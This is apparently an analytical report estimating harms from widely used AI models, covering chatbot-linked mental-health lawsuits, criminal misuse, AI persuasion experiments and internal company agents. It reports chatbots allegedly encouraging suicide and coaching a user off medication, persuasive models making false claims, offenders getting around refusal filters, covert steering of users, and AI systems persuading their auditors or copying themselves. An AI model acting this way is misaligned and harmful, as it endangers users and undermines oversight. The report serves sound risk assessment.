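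Both cases have other possible causes. Drugs set off the man's episode. The girl had a low fever and had not slept for a week, and her doctors tested her extensively for physical illness. The chatbot may have shaped what each patient believed, or made the episode worse, without starting it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that reports like these can suggest how a chatbot might feed delusions but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

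One way to estimate this harm is to count cases in medical records. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* describes a search of notes on behavioural-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers looked for mentions of AI in the notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and separated chatbot use that brought on new symptoms in healthy people from use that worsened existing ones. This distinction matters because, in someone who was already ill, only the worsening can be attributed to chatbot use. But hospital notes contain only what patients mention and staff write down, and cannot show how common such cases are among all chatbot users.

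### The lawsuits

Families have taken the most serious cases to court. By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). That month the attorneys general of eight states also sued, accusing the company of misleading users about safety and exposing residents to danger. Their suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Florida had already sued in June. No court had established the eight states' allegations when they filed.

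The private cases differ in how directly they connect the chatbot to a death. In the best-known one, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have produced chat logs that they say show ChatGPT encouraging him. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that, so far as anything can be called the cause, his own misuse of the product contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The parents of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026 aged 15, say he had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT only occasionally until January. They allege that over the next three months it steered him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism, and that nobody alerted them after he asked it about ending his life (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

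A suit from late October alleges a more direct physical cause. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication and discouraged her from telling her doctors. She died in February. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version. OpenAI removed that model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the day after she died.

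Chat logs can show what a person wrote and what ChatGPT answered, but not whether the person would otherwise have lived, which is needed to attribute the death to ChatGPT. A verdict for one family would settle that question legally for one death, but would not reveal how many others there were. Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to count these deaths, because some claims may turn out to be wrong and many families never see the chat logs or never sue. All the cases above are in American courts, although most of ChatGPT's users presumably live outside the United States.

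### Evidence that chatbots help

Many people seek emotional support from chatbots. Aquilina cites a national survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support. Many of those users presumably had no therapist, so the right comparison for them may be between chatbot support and no help at all.

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot designed as a therapist. In a 2025 trial, Dartmouth College researchers gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders four weeks of access to it and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half among depressed users, a much larger improvement than in the waiting group. But comparisons with a waiting list tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, because people on the list receive nothing, and the researchers also monitored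 Therabot's conversations for safety. Kirk and colleagues caution that their own results describe general-purpose AI, and the Therabot trial likewise provides little evidence about ChatGPT.

The evidence that ordinary companion chatbots help users is weaker. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. As with the lawsuits, nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. Still, an analyst who counts deaths blamed on chatbots as evidence of harm should count these reports as evidence of benefit, or discount both.

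### The range the evidence allows

Loneliness is the only harm for which a trial provides a usable estimate. Zhao and colleagues measured an increase in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations. If that effect applied to all of ChatGPT's weekly users, and loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the share of users who are "very lonely" (as lonely as the loneliest 10% of people without the effect) would rise from 10% to about 11.9%, or roughly 20 million more people. The trial's margin of error gives a range of about 2 million to about 45 million. The 20 million estimate is probably too high, because the trial recruited daily users and many weekly users open ChatGPT far less often.

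The evidence does not support a numerical estimate for psychosis. Chatbots have plausibly worsened delusions in some people who were already ill or at risk, but no study shows how many people this has happened to, or how many of them would have become just as ill anyway.

If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the worldwide rate, about 108,000 of them do so each year. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1%, the difference would be about 1,100 deaths a year, and no study described here could detect it. A 10% increase, or about 11,000 deaths, might also go unnoticed for a while. In a country where half the population used ChatGPT, it would raise the national total by only 5%, and suicide totals can change that much for other reasons. Larger effects would be increasingly easy to see in the records of countries where most people use chatbots.

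The evidence is therefore consistent with anything from a net saving of lives to about 10,000 additional deaths a year. The lower part of the range is more plausible, since the trials found little or no effect on mood, and there are only dozens of lawsuits even though lawyers are actively bringing them. If families sue over one in every ten or twenty deaths that ChatGPT contributed to, the total so far would be in the hundreds, or perhaps somewhat over a thousand. This estimate assumes that every allegation is true and ignores any lives that ChatGPT has saved.

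## Estimating harm from misuse of public models

Psychological harm probably rises roughly in proportion to the number of users, but deliberate misuse does not, because a determined criminal will look for a capable model whether it has a million users or a billion. A few determined criminals can also do more damage than thousands of clumsy ones.

### How misuse grows with the number of users

For misuse, it helps to split the rate in the basic formula into steps:

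> added harm = users × share who intend harm × share of those who get past the safeguards × extra damage per offender

The extra damage is the marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues describe, measured per offender.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the invented chatbot's 20 million users, or 2,000 people, tries to use it for petty fraud. The safeguards stop three-quarters of them, and each of the other 500 steals $2,000 a year more than they otherwise would, for a total of $1 million. Suppose also that ten professional groups in the world want the model for computer break-ins. Three get past the safeguards, and each causes $20 million of extra damage. If the number of users doubles, petty fraud doubles to $2 million, but there are still only ten professional groups, so the total rises from $61 million to $62 million. A psychological harm that affects a fixed share of users would double.

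This result assumes that professionals will seek out a model however many other users it has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the best support for this assumption, describing offenders who went to great trouble to reach Anthropic's models. Some hid their location because they worked from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group failed, but a small customer base would not have deterred it.

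Safeguards also work differently against professionals, who can keep trying after a refusal. If a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, who still used it to build spying software. An analyst should therefore estimate the share of offenders the safeguards stop, which may be far lower than the share of requests they stop.

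### Offenders the companies have caught

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These four cases show how many people a small group can affect.

| Offender | Scale, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Broke into one software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers |
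| A spying operation linked to Russia | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from one of them |
| An app studio in China | Ran fake dating profiles that chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Probably a single consultant in Mali | Built a surveillance system for the state covering about 25 million SIM cards |

Anthropic warns that these cases are its most notable and novel, not typical ones, so they exaggerate how concentrated misuse is. They also include all the damage done with AI, even damage that would have happened without it. Mali's intelligence service could presumably have hired other engineers or bought a commercial system, in which case Claude made the surveillance system cheaper and quicker to build. Banning the consultant did not disable the system, which runs on the service's own computers with a different model.

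The same investigators think AI is increasing the number of capable offenders. One French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic judges that a year earlier, such an operation would have required many skilled people. If that trend continues, the number of users will matter more, because a larger share of malicious users will be able to do serious damage.

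The best-known case of AI-assisted espionage dates from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to run much of a hacking campaign. Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the certification provider AI CERTs, which adds that some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited. The percentage measures labour saved, and a state can usually pay for labour, so the spread of the method matters more for estimating harm. By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing the method among every kind of offender it investigated, from state services to individuals working alone.

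OpenAI's published cases are mostly more ordinary. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes two scams and four covert influence operations. The scams involved romance fraud and fake legal services, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). An earlier edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes a scam network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to make its existing work faster and less prone to error. Offenders like these were already in business, so the extra damage from their use of AI may be a modest fraction of the total.

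Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an industrial scale. Google also announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented this. If so, the case adds nothing to realized harm, but an estimate of expected harm for the coming year should include the chance that the next such attack succeeds.

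### Fraud

The most useful official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which first counted AI-related cases separately in its report on 2025. More than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports the centre's totals as 1,008,597 complaints and almost $21 billion in losses, so AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

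The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and about $21,000 across all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to take large sums, made up 71% of the AI-related losses ($632 million) but only 41% of losses from all internet crime, so the higher average does not show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal.

The FBI says that its AI figures may be too low. They very likely understate fraud involving AI, because victims can report AI only if they notice it. But the losses *caused* by AI could still be lower than $893 million, since many of these criminals would have stolen the money anyway. If AI made the difference in a third of the recorded losses, for example, it caused about $300 million of them. Some of the tools were probably specialised programs for cloning voices or faking video, which would further reduce the share due to public frontier models.

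The growth in fraud losses puts a rough ceiling on the losses caused by AI. Reported American losses rose by 26%, or about $4.3 billion, in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. AI could have caused more than that only if losses would otherwise have fallen, or if it was already causing substantial losses in 2024. It very probably caused much less, because reported losses were rising quickly before ChatGPT existed. An estimate of a few hundred million to $2 billion a year in reported American losses seems reasonable, though it is based more on judgement than measurement. Including unreported fraud and victims in other countries would raise the estimate.

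In the Chinese dating app scam, the studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. It would take about 170 people, each sending 1,000 messages a day, to match that. The studio hired some people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls. Without AI it would probably have run a smaller scam, so the baseline for measuring AI's contribution is somewhere between zero and the actual number of victims.

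Safeguards did little in this case. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that the company advertised the profiles as human. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. A filter that judges one conversation at a time cannot reliably detect this kind of fraud.

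### Sexualised images made with Grok

The number of users matters a great deal for misuse that requires no skill. In early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images, which Grok posted on the social network X. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. Grok posted those images over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

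The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a higher estimate. It used an AI tool to classify a sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The group also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. That estimate must rest on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction.

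The Times count is better for a cautious estimate of harm to women because its definition is narrower. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the campaign group did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of people who do not exist. Neither count gives the number of victims, since a single woman could appear in hundreds of images. The harm to her would also depend partly on who saw them.

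Most of the sexualised images made with Grok would probably not have been made without it, even if some users would have found another tool. Other tools for making such images already existed, including open models that Kapoor and colleagues had identified as a considerable risk in 2024. But the Times found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised fakes on other websites. Grok was also built into a social network, so a user could make an image and publish it in one step.

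Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to digitally undress real people. According to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), several governments, including Malaysia's, had banned Grok, and some lifted their bans after xAI added safeguards. Before those changes, nearly all offenders must have got past the safeguards. A safeguard introduced before release would have prevented much of the harm.

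### Help with biology

Misuse of biology is the opposite case, in which very few people would try but success could be catastrophic. Estimates of the extra help a model gives are usually guesswork, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

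For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

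Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The similar completion rates therefore do not prove that AI does not help.

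Other results point to a modest benefit. In growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

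The participants' opinions suggest why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also made mistakes that a novice could not recognise.

These results now describe an older generation of models. Hong and colleagues advise against using them as a worst-case estimate. Their trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it excluded experts, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that, given the evidence, it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

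Anthropic's September report includes five cases of professional scientists using Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu, but filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour.

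Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with the state institutions of hostile countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This evidence doesn't give a rate of harm, but it does show that some of the people with the most relevant skills already use public models, which the trial of novices could not show. In the formula, the number of novices matters less than how much a model helps a few experts, and nobody has published a comparable measurement of that help. A single mass-casualty attack could outweigh all the other misuse described here, so its probability needs a separate estimate.

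### What the record misses

Companies can count only the misuse they detect. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated checks and its own investigations. A stricter filter or a larger team would have found more, so a rising number of bans could mean more misuse or better detection. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of offenders. Two linked Iranian units ran 16 accounts, while one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

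The method ecologists use to count wild animals might also work for counting criminal groups that misuse AI models. Suppose one AI company identifies 100 groups, another independently identifies 80, and 20 groups appear on both lists. The second company's list contains a fifth of the first company's groups, so it probably contains about a fifth of all groups, which puts the total at about 400. The method requires groups to use both companies' models, and OpenAI reports that offenders increasingly use several models. It also requires the companies to search independently, but in practice they exchange tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

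Victims can rarely supply the missing information. Someone who loses money to a stranger online usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages, and the owner of stolen data may never learn how the thief got in. The Grok images are unusual because they appeared in public with their origin shown. This helps explain why their count is so much better than the figures for fraud, but it is not much evidence that they did more harm.

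Even perfect detection of misuse would not reveal how much harm the public models added, because some offenders would have used an open-weight model instead. Anthropic describes a platform for researchers that automatically switched to more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, the operator returned within days. Withdrawing one company's chatbot would probably prevent only part of the harm its users do, and the smallest share of the harm done by skilled offenders, who can most easily switch to another model.

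However, public deployment can affect which alternatives offenders have. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It attributes more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, and Alibaba has released many of its models for anyone to download. Anthropic says that all the attempts targeted models on general release, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account needs independent confirmation. If it is right, public deployment helped to create some of the alternatives, and an analyst who subtracts everything offenders could have done with them will underestimate the harm from public deployment.

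## Estimating harm from AI persuasion

A person who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot may not have been harmed, because people also change their minds for good reasons. An analyst therefore has to estimate how many views AI changes and then decide how much of that change is harmful, for instance because it rests on false claims or because someone arranged it in secret. Fraud doesn't require this second step, since the loss is itself the harm. Apart from work on delusions and emotional dependence, most of the evidence on persuasion concerns political opinions.

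### From one conversation to a population

The simplest estimate multiplies three quantities:

> lasting changes of view = people who have the conversation × share whose view changes × part of the change that lasts

Suppose a campaign gets 10 million people to talk to a persuasive chatbot, and support among them for the campaign's policy rises by 3 percentage points, or 300,000 people. If a third of the rise lasts, the campaign has produced 100,000 lasting changes of view.

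The 3 points in this example are a share of people, but most experiments report the average movement on a scale from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). An average rise of 3 could mean that 3 people in 100 moved from 0 to 100, or that everyone moved by 3 and hardly anyone crossed from opposition to support. Multiplying it by 10 million therefore does not give the number of people who switched sides.

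The example also assumes that nobody argues the other way. Suppose instead that the campaign reaches 6 million of these people and a rival with an equally good chatbot reaches the other 4 million. The campaign gains 60,000 lasting supporters and the rival gains 40,000, so the net change is 20,000. The net change is what matters for an election result, because opposing shifts cancel out. But if both chatbots spread falsehoods, the total matters, because one side's false beliefs do not cancel the other's.

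### What the experiments measured

In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain discussed politics with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement before and after. Averaged across combinations of model and instructions, the conversations moved participants' agreement about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Among participants who talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month.

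Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. A conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a single 200-word message. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

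In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among participants who opposed the chatbot's candidate. AIhub reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect of political advertising.

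According to Scientific American, the same team found larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. In Massachusetts, where the chatbots discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Most voters have presumably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, so an estimate for one kind of question may not apply to another.

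Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

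The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won by about 4 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply.

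In a separate test, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control group, while talking to professional canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for the charity, raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, although only £1 was at stake. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

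| Experiment | People | Immediate effect of AI | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | About 9 points on a 100-point scale | 36% to 42% after a month (GPT-4o only) |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (US election) | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 (opinions) | 4,055 | About 13 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

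The worked example's assumption that one-third of changes last is therefore reasonable for a vote a month away. The 2026 follow-up suggests about 14% for a vote most of a year away, which would reduce the 100,000 lasting changes to about 42,000. The 14% is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 3% to 26%.

### Accuracy

With some qualifications, the 2025 British study supports the claim that more persuasive AI is often less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings the researchers compared with those of professionals, judged 81% of all claims accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. But among models that the researchers had trained in the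 same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing, so falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people. It seems more likely that persuasive models are less accurate because they have to produce many claims and quickly run out of good ones. The most persuasive configurations averaged 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. That is about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. At that rate, a chatbot built to persuade would make roughly 66 million false claims over 10 million conversations, whichever side it argued for.

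People are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, whether listeners felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The baseline for estimating harm is what the same people would otherwise have heard, which in politics is often selective or misleading too.

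### From paid participants to an electorate

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Real campaigns have to win people's attention first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure how hard this is. They advertised on Meta's platforms, offering $1 to anyone who talked to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

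At that rate, a campaign that shows an advertisement to 10 million people gets about 88,000 conversations. If the shift is again 3 points and a third of it lasts, the campaign produces about 900 lasting changes of view instead of 100,000. To get 10 million conversations, it would have to show the advertisement to more than a billion people.

Chen and colleagues also ran experiments that measured persuasion as a share of people, as the formula requires. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after a conversation with Claude or a video of a human advocate. About 5 points of the increase remained five weeks later. From such results, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising.

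The two costs rest on very different assumptions. For advertising, the researchers assumed only 1% of the effect measured in a survey would appear in real life, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter. For the chatbot, they assumed the whole effect would carry over. Chatbots could therefore be either cheaper or much more expensive than advertisements. The tests used 2024 and early 2025 versions of Claude. Newer models may persuade better, but that would make little difference to people who never open the chat.

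Ben Tappin, who worked on both British studies, makes this argument more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, goes further, predicting that most people will continue to see little political news, so AI will rarely cause lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion.

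Many people bring political questions to chatbots unprompted. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered American voters polled in May 2026 planned to get political information from a chatbot. But these users choose the questions, and they may want a polling date or a summary of a candidate's tax plan. An ordinary chatbot is not trying to persuade them, so the experimental effects probably overstate the effect of a typical exchange.

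Field evidence from elections is thinner than the laboratory evidence, and it points towards small effects on votes. Macdonald (2026) reports that a voter-information chatbot in Canada improved people's knowledge of the issues but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Around election day in November 2024, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot built on the official voter guide. Those voters answered detailed questions about the ballot measures better than voters who used an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident. Both chatbots were designed to inform, so the studies provide little evidence about chatbots designed to promote a candidate.

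The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised experiment closer to real campaigning, run on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections. An AI talks to people who distrust the electoral system to try to reduce their belief in conspiracy theories. Even a clear result would cover only people who agreed to take part. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to talk with voters, but they have little reason to publish a controlled comparison.

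Opinions also have to turn into actions before they affect an election. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people talked to a model that urged them to sign a real British petition, and the researchers counted only those who completed the signing process. The conversations had sizable effects on signing. However, the conversations that change opinions most do not necessarily change behaviour most, so an analyst cannot infer votes from a shift on an opinion scale.

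### Small effects that add up

Persuasion is the hardest harm to estimate by counting exposure. Each effect is small, it can go in either direction, and the person affected usually has no reason to complain. If opinion were evenly divided and a chatbot moved one user in 100 towards a party, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to detect the effect reliably. That total is slightly larger than the entire 2025 British study. Asking people's opinions beforehand would reduce the number needed, but few studies would be large enough even then.

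Repeated conversations make the total effect even harder to estimate. Suppose someone has one political conversation with a chatbot each month, and each produces a 3-point shift on the 100-point scale. If two-thirds of the remaining shift fades each month, the total just after each conversation levels off at 4.5 points. If instead a seventh of every shift stays indefinitely, as the 2026 follow-up might suggest, a year of conversations leaves a lasting shift of about 5 points, which keeps growing with further conversations. Both calculations assume that the twelfth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note that researchers generally accept that the effects of partisan media both fade quickly and accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of repeated conversations with chatbots open.

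The harm itself may not grow smoothly either. Changing 100,000 votes could reverse an election won by 50,000 votes, but not one won by 2 million. Expected harm therefore depends on how likely the election is to be close and how bad the wrong result would be. Counting conversations measures neither. Expected harm from false beliefs is easier to estimate because it rises with every conversation.

### One owner steering a widely used model

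Rival campaigns need access to equally good tools to cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that even then, the companies that supply the tools could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a single company steered a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, its small effects on each user would all push in the same direction. The risk would then come from both mass exposure through public deployment and concentrated capability, because a few people inside the company would control the chatbot's effect.

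To make chatbots more persuasive, researchers in the 2025 British study trained a scoring model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. A user would see only an ordinary answer. The method added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. It also made one small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Persuasive skill is therefore fairly easy to obtain, and the advantage that the owner of a popular chatbot has over others is its audience.

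Suppose 15% of a country's 50 million voters ask a chatbot about politics. If the chatbot's owner secretly wins over a net 1% of those 7.5 million people from one party to another, 75,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 150,000, or 0.3% of the vote. This would decide only a very close election, but the same owner could steer many elections and issues at once, for years, at little cost. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that persuading millions of people directly could change mass opinion much faster than persuasion that spreads from person to person.

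An owner who covertly used a chatbot to steer users would risk detection, because users can compare its answers with those of rival chatbots, and outsiders can put thousands of political questions to a public model far more cheaply than they can run a trial on voters. Exposure would also weaken the effect, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are harder to persuade once they think a model is politically biased. An owner could make detection harder by steering only certain users, or only in the last weeks of a campaign. None of the experiments above tested covert steering by an owner, so its probability is a matter of judgement. Covert steering belongs in the estimate for public deployment because it would end if the company withdrew the chatbot, though the safeguards against it would have to work inside the company.

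Persuasion can also do harm when it reaches very few people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with goals of its own could influence the people who audit it. An internal model might need to convince only a handful of employees that a test result was harmless or that an agent should have wider permissions.

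## Estimating harm from AI agents inside the companies

Most internal activity comes from agents, which can work around the clock, so agent-hours measure it better than the number of users does.

### Agent-hours as exposure

Anthropic had 30,000 agents running at once in August 2026. If that many ran continuously for a year, they would accumulate about 263 million agent-hours (30,000 × 24 × 365), equal to the working hours of about 146,000 full-time employees at 1,800 hours each. This estimate extrapolates from one month on one company's main platform. The industry total must be higher, since it includes other companies' agents.

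Anthropic made a billion screening decisions in August, equivalent to about 12 billion a year. That count is a firmer measure of agent activity than hours, which count idle and busy agents alike. The screening blocked roughly one action for every 1,000 agent-hours. At that rate, a full-time employee would do something their employer had to stop about once every six or seven months, although some of the blocked actions were probably harmless.

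People see little of this activity. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for detailed human supervision, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). At least one person usually reads a chatbot's bad answer, but perhaps nobody ever reads what an internal agent did in a particular hour.

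### What raises the stakes of an hour

An hour of chatbot use mostly affects the person chatting, but in the same hour an internal agent with permission to change its company's code can introduce a fault that later spreads to every system using that code. Agents with access to computing clusters could also run copies of themselves without permission. This would take a great deal of computing power, and frontier companies have more of it than almost anyone.

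Agents that help train the next model could also pass flaws on to it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models already account for much of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Secure AI Now's campaign newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* emphasises that such agents have broad permissions over the research and infrastructure that will produce their successors.

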